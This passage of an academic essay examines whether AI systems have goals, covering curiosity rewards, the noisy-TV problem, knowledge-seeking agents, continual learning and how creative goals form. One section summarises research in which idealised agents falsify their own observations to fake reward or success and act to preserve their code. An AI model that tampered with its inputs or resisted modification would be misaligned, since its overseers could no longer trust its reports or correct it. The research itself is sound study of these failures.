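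The experiment is good evidence that a model's consistent ranking need not motivate it, though only for these models and for writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted which donations a model recommended and which requests it refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. A model's ranking may therefore guide its advice without affecting its effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to strategic games by checking whether the preferences that explain a model's play also fit its answers in fifteen separate choice tests.

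Poor performance can also be due to a lack of ability. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish this from a failure to use the abilities a model has. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, they first measure a model's abilities in controlled settings, then work out the best it could do with those abilities, and compare this with what it does. For example, if a task has three independent steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time when tested on that step alone, it should complete the whole task about 73% of the time. If it manages only 40%, it is not making full use of its abilities. This method comes closer than forced choices to measuring whether a system pursues a goal, but it tests goals that an experimenter sets, whereas Mazeika and colleagues were looking for goals that nobody had intended.

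*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines consistency in a different way, by looking at the mistakes a model makes when it attempts the same task repeatedly. It uses the standard division of error into two parts,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},$$

and defines incoherence as the share of the error that is due to variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The first pattern is what one would expect from a system that steadily pursues the wrong objective, while the second looks more like an industrial accident.

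The paper tests Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe with a single goal. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. This result is compatible with another study's finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes in the same order every time and still make scattered mistakes during a long task.

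Neither bias nor variance is enough to tell whether a system has a goal. A calculator with a faulty chip may give the same wrong answer every time, though it has no goal. A system that does have a goal may vary its actions when several would serve the goal equally well. A novelist who wrote the opening of her book ten times would probably produce ten different openings while trying to write the same good novel. We also couldn't divide her error into bias and variance, because there is no correct opening to compare hers with.

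## Learning as an objective

Someone who wants to learn about the world can check their predictions against it. Researchers have used this to turn the goal into a quantity that a machine can maximise. One candidate is surprise, which measures how badly an agent predicted what it observed. Another is information gain, which measures how much the observation changed its beliefs. A third is compression progress, which measures how much more briefly the agent can now describe everything it has observed.

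### Surprise and information gain

The surprise of an observation $x$ is

$$-\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. The result is in bits. An observation the agent was certain of has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. An agent that earns surprise as its reward goes wherever its predictions are worst, which is often where it has the most to learn.

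Information gain compares the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. If the agent spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses $\theta$, the gain is

$$IG(x)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}.$$

It is 0 when the observation leaves every probability where it was.

Suppose an agent has a coin that it knows to be fair. Every toss has a surprise of 1 bit, but no toss changes what the agent believes about the coin, so the information gain is always 0. A second coin always lands the same way, but the agent doesn't know which way. The first toss has a surprise of 1 bit. It also raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1/2 to 1, which is an information gain of 1 bit. After that, the agent can predict every toss, so surprise and information gain are both 0.

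An agent that maximises surprise should therefore keep tossing the fair coin, because a thousand tosses give it 1,000 bits of surprise, while the second coin would give it only 1. An agent that maximises information gain tosses the second coin once and then looks for something else to learn.

Most observations fall between these cases. A third coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, so the agent expects heads with probability 3/4, and the average surprise of the first toss is about 0.81 bits. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. Heads would only raise the probability of two heads from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The average gain is 0.31 bits. The other 0.5 bits of surprise are noise, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and then even someone who knew this could not predict the toss. In general,

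$$\text{expected surprise}=\text{expected information gain}+\text{expected noise}.$$

As a surprise-seeking agent explores and learns, its information gain shrinks but the noise remains, so a growing share of its reward comes from things it can never learn to predict.

Surprise can be a good guide where there is little noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents predicted a condensed description of the next screen, and their reward was the squared error of the prediction, which is equivalent to surprise under a simple model of errors. They were never rewarded for the game's score, but the better of the two main versions still outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

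This can happen in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the ball stays in play. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict. The agent therefore avoids dying, even though Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game.

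Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so exploring and scoring often coincide. If so, the result depends largely on how the games were designed. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one.

### The noisy TV

Schmidhuber (2008) recounts in *Driven by Compression Progress* that his first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant the agent was about to improve. In 1991 he pointed out that such an agent will concentrate on whatever is random or too hard for it, because its errors there stay high. He proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead.

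Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television showing white noise and never leaves. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) notes that a coin flip would attract the agent too. It traces prediction errors to four causes: too few examples, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and a training process that fails to find the best prediction. Only errors from the first cause are a useful guide to exploration, but the agent is rewarded for errors from all four.

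*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one remedy for noise, in which the agent predicts only the features of a scene that it can affect. This should exclude a television on the far side of the room. Burda and colleagues defeated the method by giving an agent in a 3D maze a remote control for the TV. The agent could then earn reward by changing the picture instead of making progress through the maze. The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually recovered.

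Random network distillation changes what the agent has to predict. A second network, whose random settings never change, converts each observation into numbers, and the agent tries to predict those numbers. The same observation always produces the same numbers, so the agent's errors shrink as the observation becomes familiar. This amounts to a reward for novelty, which a television can supply endlessly. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) discusses a reward that would resist a TV switching between a few preset pictures but could trap an agent forever in front of a TV that kept showing new pictures.

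Another remedy is to have the agent estimate the variance of each observation and reward it only for prediction error above that variance. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. The squared error is then always 0.25, which equals the variance, so the reward is 0. But the agent must first learn these variances. Hou, An and Du (2025) argue in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that most such methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of data, and that noise dominates exploration in the meantime.

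Hou and colleagues return to rewarding improvement. If $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the squared prediction error, their reward is

$$r=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}]-\varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

where a second network estimates how large the error would have been before the model's last update. If the usual error in one part of a maze falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the agent earns $\log 4\approx1.39$. In front of the TV, the error stays at about the same level and the agent earns roughly nothing. In noisy tests, their agents explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using several rival methods.

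They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that each is 0 when the other is. Their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain seems too strong, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the observation with the larger reward is the more informative one.

The problem is still a standard test. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent explores a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 new random black or white pixels on every visit. The best guess for each random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error in those cells stays at about $\sqrt{200}\times0.5\approx7.07$ however long the agent trains. The experimenters judge each agent by its predictions in the 450 predictable cells, which they can identify because they built the grid.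 An agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know in advance what it can learn to predict.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's fullest version of his idea measures descriptions rather than predictions. The agent stores its whole history $h$, and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits in which a compressor $p$ can record it. When learning improves the compressor, the agent earns

$$r=C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

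An agent that has recorded 1,000 tosses of the one-sided coin, at one bit each, can replace the record with "heads, 1,000 times". If that takes 20 bits, the agent earns 980. A record of 1,000 fair tosses almost certainly cannot be shortened much, so the agent earns nothing. It also earns nothing in a dark room, where the history is already easy to describe.

In this theory, data is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. Schmidhuber applies this to choosing a song. A song you have just heard ten times has no regularities left for you to find, and a song in a completely strange style sounds like noise, so the best choice is somewhere in between. The theory also explains how two people who start with different knowledge can disagree about music without either being wrong. For example, listeners who have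 studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schoenberg more than those who haven't.

Under this measure, an agent can gain by thinking as well as by observing. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of falling objects, which people had already watched for centuries. An ideal reasoner would gain no information from data it had already taken into account, but real agents never work out everything that follows from what they have seen. Similarly, a statistical learner that looks at a limited run of π's digits can't predict the next one better than chance, but an agent that discovers a short program for generating them all can greatly shorten its record.

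However, the reward depends on how much stored data a regularity covers, so its size can be odd. If the agent had noticed the pattern after 100 heads rather than 1,000, it would have received only about 80 bits for the same discovery. An agent could therefore increase its reward by accumulating repetitive data before its compressor detects the pattern.

Another difficulty is knowing when to give up. Schmidhuber's agent gets bored with anything that seems likely to remain incompressible, given its experience so far. This stops it from watching the noisy television indefinitely, but a hard subject can also look like noise for a long time. He reports making hundreds of failed attempts before finding the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings. An agent that expected a breakthrough would persist, since its objective is to maximise future progress, but a beginner in a difficult field has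 little basis for that expectation. Schmidhuber acknowledges that predicting future progress may be very difficult. Measuring past progress also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to test both compressors on everything it has stored.

Schmidhuber suggested testing the theory by asking people to rate their enjoyment as they learned to predict sequences of events. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their learning progress when they explore. This finding supports the theory as an account of human psychology, but it is much weaker support for Schmidhuber's claim that art and science are by-products of the same drive.

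### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau asked how an ideal reasoner would behave if it wanted only to learn. In Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the answer is an agent that needs no teacher to hand out rewards and tries to explore its whole world. It weighs up possible environments as AIXI does, but its utility function is

$$u(h)=-\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments that are consistent with the history $h$. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and tries to have ruled out as much as possible by then.

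With eight equally likely environments, an experiment that divides them into two groups of four always rules out half of them, and three such experiments can identify the true one. An experiment with the same result in all eight rules out none. The agent therefore looks for observations it cannot predict. Orseau proved that, for a class of planning horizons, the agent eventually does as well by this standard as one that knew the true environment from the beginning.

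The proof covers deterministic worlds, in which each action has one definite result. Such worlds have no noise, so surprise and information gain are the same thing, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that agents seeking either one coincide there. But when the 2011 agent observes repeated tosses of a fair coin, it treats them as a fixed sequence that it doesn't yet know, because all its hypotheses are deterministic. Each toss rules out about half of the remaining sequences, so by the agent's own measure it learns 1 bit every time, without end. Orseau conceded in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the agent might stare at a detuned television for ever.

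Information gain depends on what the hypotheses are about. If the agent is already certain that the coin is fair, a toss gives it no information about the coin's fairness, but 1 bit about how that toss landed. Someone has to decide which of these counts as learning about the world.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, dealt with noise by including hypotheses that involve chance. The two kinds of agent then part ways. If $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all the environments, they maximise

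$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(h)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_\xi[IG(h)]$$

respectively. The first quantity is expected surprise, and an agent that maximises it still gets stuck on noise. The 2013 agent maximises the second, expected information gain, and Orseau and colleagues prove that it doesn't count noise as information.

The knowledge-seeking agent also provably learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is a strong form of learning. A reward-seeker that earns enough from a red button may never find out what a blue one does, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay ignorant in this way for ever. For a knowledge-seeker, not knowing what the blue button does is a reason to press it. The agent also avoids inescapable traps, presumably because there is little left to learn inside one. Like AIXI, it is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run when its hypotheses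 include every computable environment.

### A device that falsifies observations

An agent that can tamper with its own senses may not need to do what its designers wanted. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The agent can send the box a program that rewrites every observation before the agent receives it. They compare four agents that reason the same way but have different utility functions.

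| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | reward, which is part of its observations | shows itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeker | reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | shows itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | correct predictions of its observations | shows itself a predictable sequence |
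| Knowledge-seeker | the environments it can rule out | avoids using the box constantly |

The first three agents don't need to be certain that the box works to use it. If $\bar r$ is the average reward the reinforcement learner could otherwise expect, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.5, that is about 67%. The goal-seeker's utility halves with each step of delay, so if it could fake success in one step but would need ten to actually succeed, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough.

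The knowledge-seeker learns nothing about the outside world from false observations because it wrote the program that produces them. It can learn more from the world beyond the box, which is more complex. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed, and that it may be the best model for an artificial general intelligence.

They offer informal arguments rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. The knowledge-seeker mistakes noise for information, and Orseau later conceded in the interview that staring at a detuned TV could well count as self-delusion. The 2013 agent does not make that mistake.

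Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. With the box available, the reinforcement learner comes to act as if its only aim were to survive, because it can get the maximum reward for as long as its code stays unchanged. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, but it does so to keep learning. This is an attractive property, but it only guarantees that the agent seeks real information, which may still be information that nobody else considers worth having.

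### What the bits leave out

Someone who memorises a list of 1,000 random digits gains $1{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx3{,}322$ bits of information, because each digit had ten equally likely values before she saw it. Few people would say that she had learned much. The list is a fixed part of the world and she knows something at the end that she didn't know before, so this problem is different from the noisy TV.

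| | 1,000 tosses of a coin known to be fair | 1,000 tosses of the one-sided coin | 1,000 random digits, read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1,000 bits | 1 bit | 3,322 bits |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit | 3,322 bits |
| Compression progress | 0 | up to about 980 bits | 0 |

The fair-coin column assumes that the hypotheses are about the coin, and the last column that they are about the list. Compression progress scores the digits most sensibly, since they have no shorter description to find. It also captures part of what people mean by understanding. A biology student could memorise 1,000 letters of a DNA sequence, worth 2 bits each, without understanding anything. If she learns that each letter on one strand determines its partner on the other, she can halve the description of every double-stranded sequence she sees.

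But compression progress doesn't measure how important or useful information is. A learner with a long enough record of a city's bus stops might save more bits by finding a pattern in their serial numbers than by discovering that germs cause disease. Whether a particular mushroom is poisonous may be a single bit, but that bit is more useful to a hungry hiker than all 3,322 bits of the digits.

A defender of utility functions can reply that these are faults of particular measures, and that a better measure could include whatever is missing. For example, it could weight knowledge by topic, with a high weight for genetics and none for random digits. The theory allows this if the learner's preferences among states of knowledge satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the weights are hard to find, especially for topics the learner has not yet thought of.

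Another way to improve the measure is to count only information that leads to better decisions. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Suppose the mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous, and eating it is worth 1 if it is edible and −100 if it is poisonous. A hiker who doesn't know which it is should leave it and get 0. If she could find out first, she would eat it half the time and get 0.5 on average, so the information is worth 0.5. The digits are worth nothing unless she can use them, for example as the combination to a safe. *BAMDP Shaping* uses the same standard to explain the problem with the noisy TV, which produces large prediction errors but adds no value of information.

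This standard handles usefulness well, but it needs to know what the hiker wants apart from knowledge. Learning then becomes a means to some other goal. Schmidhuber mostly defends curiosity in this way himself. He argues that designers should build it in because outside rewards are rare and a better explanation of the past tends to help with later tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. In practice, designers often add the two kinds of reward together,

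$$r=r_{\text{outside}}+\beta\,r_{\text{curiosity}},$$

and have to choose $\beta$, the rate at which learning trades off against everything else.

The defender is therefore right that a suitable function may exist. But information gain and compression progress were appealing because they seemed to define learning without anyone having to say what is worth knowing. A measure that matched our judgements about the digits, the germs and the mushroom would have to include those judgements, and making them would be most of the work of designing the measure.

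### Learning as endless adaptation

All these measures can run out. A knowledge-seeker in a small enough world will eventually know everything about it, and its expected information gain will then be 0. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to a related assumption, that learning means finding the solution to a task and can stop once the agent has found it. A program that learns Go, for example, has no further reason to learn once it has mastered the game. They propose treating learning as adaptation that need never end, and studying agents that keep improving instead of agents that reach an optimum.

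Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to make this precise. They start with a set of simple agents, called a basis. A more complicated agent may act like one member of the basis for a while and then, after some experience, like another. It has stopped learning if, after some possible history $h$, there is a member $\lambda_B$ such that

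$$\lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh')$$

for every possible continuation $h'$, where $\lambda(h)$ gives the agent's probabilities for its next action. A continual learner is an agent that switches among members of the basis and never settles on one in this sense. A problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

Abel and colleagues' main example is an environment with several hidden tasks, each with a different best policy. At every step the task has a 0.001 probability of changing, and the agent is not told when it does. Any agent that settles on one policy will eventually have the wrong one. The researchers compared two versions of a standard algorithm in an environment with ten such tasks. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards what it had just experienced, and the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning.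 Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising.

A more serious issue is that the definition depends on the basis. Consider an agent that alternates forever between pressing left and pressing right. If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", the agent never settles on either, so it is a continual learner. If the basis also contains "alternate", the agent has settled from the start, so it isn't one. Most people would say it isn't learning anything. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases on which it looks like a search through simpler agents, much as every agent maximises some utility function.

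They reply that any definition of continual learning will probably need an arbitrary reference point, but that in practice the choice is not arbitrary. An engineer who builds a neural network of a certain size has a natural reference point in all the settings of that network. This is a reasonable answer for engineers, but it means that whether an agent is still learning depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it.

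The definition also treats learning as a means to reward. Abel and colleagues assume that a reward function captures all of the agent's relevant goals, and the best agents keep learning only because doing so brings more reward. If the tasks stopped changing, an agent could find the best policy and stop learning. By contrast, a person who loves biology may keep studying it long after her job has stopped requiring anything new.

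*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that four standard parts of reinforcement learning work against continual learning: its usual model of the environment, its focus on optimal policies, its use of expected total reward as the main measure of success, and its tests, which divide experience into separate episodes. The paper proposes replacing all four together because each supports the others. Michael Bowling also led the work that established when a Markov reward can express a goal, so his doubt here is about whether total reward is the right way to evaluate an agent that never finishes learning, not about whether reward can represent preferences.

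*Three Dogmas* leaves open the question of how to evaluate an agent's progress when there is no solution to compare it with. Some standard is still necessary, because an agent can change forever without improving, as the one that alternates between left and right does.

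## Creative projects and goals that form along the way

A novelist who starts a book usually can't say what would make it good. She may have a character, a town and a first sentence, and know only that she doesn't want to repeat her last book. A year later she can explain that chapter six fails because the narrator gives too much away and the reader stops doubting him. She could not have aimed for that doubt at the start, because the book had no narrator then. A utility function for her project would have to score drafts by a standard that she works out only by writing them.

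### Finding the standard during the work

Her task is what Simon (1973), an economist and one of the founders of AI, called an ill-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. As Liu (1996) summarises Simon's account, such a problem has no definite test for a proposed solution, no clear limit on what information is relevant, and no set of legal moves. By contrast, someone solving the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit, knows that the permitted moves are to replace letters with digits, and can check any answer by adding.

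One of Simon's examples is an architect designing a house. The client provides a budget and a few wishes, which are far from enough to determine a design. The architect starts anyway, and the work brings further requirements to mind. Thinking about the heating leads the architect to consider fuel, and then where to store it. Each of these smaller problems is fairly well structured by the time the architect works on it, although the design problem as a whole was not. The psychologist Stephen Reed notes that Simon likened this to Walter Reitman's earlier claim about composing a fugue.

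Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need unknown techniques for such work. He thought the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague. Any problem will look ill structured to a solver that works one step at a time and keeps drawing new considerations from a large memory or from the outside world.

That may well be right about the ability to do the work. It is less helpful about the standard for choosing between designs, because a designer can recall both a flat roof and a pitched one when nothing the client said favours either. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) includes refining and reformulating goals among the processes of design. If designers reformulate their goals, they need some basis for judging one reformulation better than another.

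In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can reason about their final ends, the things they pursue for their own sake, by specifying them. Many philosophers have held that reason can find the means to such ends but cannot help to choose them. To specify a vague end is to add detail so that achieving the detailed version is a way of achieving the original. For example, "write a good novel" might become "write a novel whose reader keeps doubting the narrator". The novelist can then ask how well this fits with the other things she cares about and, if they clash, revise either the new goal or those other concerns, without first measuring them all on one scale.

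A defender of utility functions could say that the writer is discovering preferences she had all along. This is sometimes plausible, as when she reads a sentence and recognises what she had been trying to say. But suppose that a book with an unreliable narrator and one with a trustworthy narrator would both have suited everything she cared about at the start. She chooses the unreliable narrator and from then on strongly prefers drafts that keep the reader in doubt. If her original utility function ranked the two books equally, this strong preference is new. If it already ranked the book with the unreliable narrator higher, the defender has to explain what made that true before the writer had thought of the idea.

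### Possibilities nobody has thought of yet

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from a set of outcomes and an agent's preferences among gambles on them. In one sense, the outcomes of writing a novel are easy to specify. If a novel has 500,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are finitely many possible novels, although their number has about 739,000 digits. But the novelist has no preferences among nearly all of them, because she has never imagined them.

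AIXI avoids part of this difficulty because its hypotheses include every computable environment from the start, and its rewards determine what it values. A person works with a short list of possibilities, described in general terms, and adds to it over time. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning, in which someone finds out which of the possibilities they had already considered is true.

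In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. The old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another, just as the remaining ones do when an ordinary Bayesian rules a possibility out.

Suppose the novelist gives a probability of 0.6 to having a novel at the end of the year and 0.4 to having nothing. Then she realizes that the material could become a play, and she gives that outcome a probability of 0.25. She divides the remaining 0.75 between the other two outcomes in the same ratio as before, 1.5 to 1, so having a novel gets 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and having nothing gets 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

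The rule tells her how to adjust her probabilities, but it does not give the play a utility. Suppose the novel is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. Her year had an expected utility of 0.6 before she thought of the play, and now has

$$0.45\times1+0.30\times0+0.25\,u(\text{play}).$$

This comes to 0.50 if the play is worth 0.2, and to 0.80 if it is worth 1.4, which would make the play better than the novel. She can find the play's value by asking herself which gambles she would accept, as the theorem requires, but only after she has thought of a play and formed some idea of what a good one would be like.

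The rule also assumes that the discovery is no evidence about the old possibilities. This is reasonable if a friend mentions plays in passing, but much less so if she thinks of a play because she has noticed that all her best pages are dialogue. That pattern is also evidence that she will struggle to finish the novel, so the novel's probability should fall by more than the rule allows.

Karni and Vierø's original theory likewise assumes that the agent's attitudes to gambles on the old outcomes stay the same. But once she has imagined the play, she may think the novel has too much description by comparison. Discoveries made during creative work often change how good the earlier ideas look, so the assumption fails in many of these cases.

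In later work, Karni and Vierø let an agent expect to discover something it cannot yet describe. The novelist could put a probability of 0.1 on "something I haven't thought of" and base its value on how past surprises turned out. If they usually improved her books, she has a reason to spend longer exploring. But this value would not help her recognise a good surprise when it came, because it is an average over things she knows nothing about.

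### When the concepts change

Discovering a play adds an outcome to the list. A change of theory can be more disruptive because it may remove the terms in which someone stated a goal. Peter de Blanc discussed this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent's utility function refers to those things and a better model doesn't include them, the function no longer defines a goal for the agent.

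For example, a machine might aim to increase the number of fish in a bay, using a model that counts whales as fish. It then adopts a better theory, in which whales are mammals. De Blanc suggested looking for a correspondence, possibly probabilistic, between the states of the old and new models that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. If a fish was worth 1, and a whale corresponded to the old "fish" with probability 0.7 and otherwise to something worth 0, the whale would be worth 0.7.

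This is a sensible default when a new theory divides the world slightly differently. However, the correspondence depends on how things behave, which may have little to do with why anyone valued them. The right value is 0 if the designers wanted fish for food and people in the area don't eat whales, but it may be more than 1 if the designers wanted a lively sea.

The novelist can face the same problem with a concept from literary criticism. Suppose she sets out to write a tragedy, then comes to think that the word covers two separate things, a hero's downfall and the reader's sense that it was inevitable. She could use a mapping to find out which of the two her old examples of tragedy resembled more, but not to work out which to aim for in this book.

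Goals also affect which differences people notice. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe someone planning to walk to a park. If she only wants to get there, all routes count as the same outcome. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass the café from the others. They propose that an agent's description of its situation and its evaluation of that situation both arise from its goal, instead of the description coming first.

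On this view, nobody could complete the novelist's list of outcomes before she had a goal. Two drafts that differ only in when the narrator learns about the murder were the same outcome for her until she cared about the reader's doubts. Amir and colleagues still define a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of experiences. The standard theory can therefore apply once she has the goal, but it needs a new list of outcomes when the goal changes which ones she distinguishes.

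In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski keeps most of expected utility theory but drops the list of complete outcomes. He objects to a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that an agent has a computable function that assigns a number to each complete possible world. In one of his examples, an immortal agent wants someone to press a button at some point. No program could correctly give 0 to a world in which nobody ever presses it, because at any moment someone might still do so later.

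This example may not matter much, since a theorist could consider only computable utilities and lose little of practical interest. Judging a novel, for instance, doesn't require an infinite history. Demski's more useful point is that an agent doesn't need a view about complete worlds, because it can assign values directly to events it can describe.

He takes this from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory assigns both a probability and a utility to events. If events $X$ and $Y$ cannot both happen, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

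$$U(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)\,U(X)+P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}.$$

Suppose the novelist might write about her grandmother, either as a memoir (probability 0.2, utility 0.5) or as a novel (probability 0.3, utility 0.8). The event "I write about my grandmother" then has a utility of (0.10 + 0.24)/0.5 = 0.68. She can calculate this without describing either book further or describing the rest of the world.

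If she later notices a new distinction, the formula limits how she can value the two parts. Say the grandmother might narrate the novel herself, with probability 0.1, or a granddaughter might, with probability 0.2. As long as the novel as a whole is still worth 0.8, the two versions must satisfy

$$0.1\,U(\text{grandmother narrates})+0.2\,U(\text{granddaughter narrates})=0.24.$$

If the first is worth 0.4, the second must be worth 1. The play also fits, provided she had already assigned a value to an event such as "I do something else with this material", which she can now divide.

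Jeffrey's approach suits a project that becomes more detailed over time, since it never requires a most detailed level. This removes the formal obstacle, which was the demand for a complete list. But she can't work out from the formula which of the two narrators is better. She is also free to change the 0.8, and imagining the two versions might well convince her that it was wrong. The formula keeps her values consistent with one another at any one time, but she has to find them by some other means.

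### Choosing for the person one will become

Writing a book can also change the writer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul compares choices such as becoming a parent with an imaginary offer to become a vampire. People can't know what these experiences are like until they have them, and the experiences can also change what people care about most. Paul argues that people can't make such choices by imagining each outcome and assigning it a value, because they don't know enough to have any basis for those values.

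A beginner could ask people who have already written a novel. If 70% of first-time novelists say they are glad they did it, she can use that figure as a probability. People reasonably make many decisions, such as choosing a treatment or a career, partly on such evidence. Paul doubts that it is enough for choices about what kind of person to be. The survey describes how other people turned out, and the beginner may reasonably want her own view of what matters to play some part. Even the 70% may be glad only because writing a novel changed their preferences. Paul suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become.

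Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about gradual changes that people work towards. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. The student needs the class because she does not yet enjoy the music much, but she already sees enough value in it to have a reason to go. She acts for a value that she knows she grasps only imperfectly. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, though she knows that chocolate is not the point.

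Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a better reason the student does not have yet. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which someone pursues a value she already understands, such as wealth or fame. Ambition fits an ordinary utility function easily. Aspiration is harder to fit because the student's present preferences seem too weak to explain her effort, and her future preferences do not exist yet.

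A student who takes a class to become a music lover already has a preference for acquiring that love of music, and she could measure it by how much she would pay for the class. But that amount would reflect how much she now wants to become a music lover, based on a vague idea of what that involves. She couldn't use it to judge whether she was listening well. People who aspire to a value correct themselves as they go and try to improve on their earlier idea of it, whereas with a utility function, the preferences it represents are the standard.

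#### Weighing past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew defends expected utility against problems of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person at different times somewhat like a group of people who have to make a joint decision. Each self has its own utilities, and the person should decide by a weighted average of them:

$$U(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,u_i(o),$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of self $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. If she is unsure what she will come to value, she can average over the possibilities, as she would with any other uncertainty.

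Suppose the novelist must choose between a thriller and an experimental novel. As a girl, she dreamed of writing thrillers, and she still slightly prefers them. But she expects that a year of work on the experimental book would change her taste so much that she would be very glad to have written it. The numbers for her future self are those of the person she would become after each choice, and the weights are listed in the order past, present, future.

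| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Experimental novel | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The method handles changes of taste without contradiction, and it explains why a sensible person might give some weight to preferences she doesn't have yet. However, the choice here depends on the weights, and averaging requires a common scale for the different selves, which the theorem does not supply.

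Pettigrew's formula has a further limit for creative work. It needs each self's utilities for the options, so the novelist must already be able to describe the options and guess how her later self would rate them. She can probably do this for "thriller" and "experimental novel", but not for the draft she will have next spring, which will contain ideas she hasn't had yet.

#### The standards one will come to hold

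A different reply is to state the goal in a way that allows for all this. The novelist wants to make something good by the standards she will come to hold. If $w_h$ is the finished book in history $h$, and $s_h$ is the standard she holds at the end of that history, her utility function is

$$u(h)=s_h(w_h).$$

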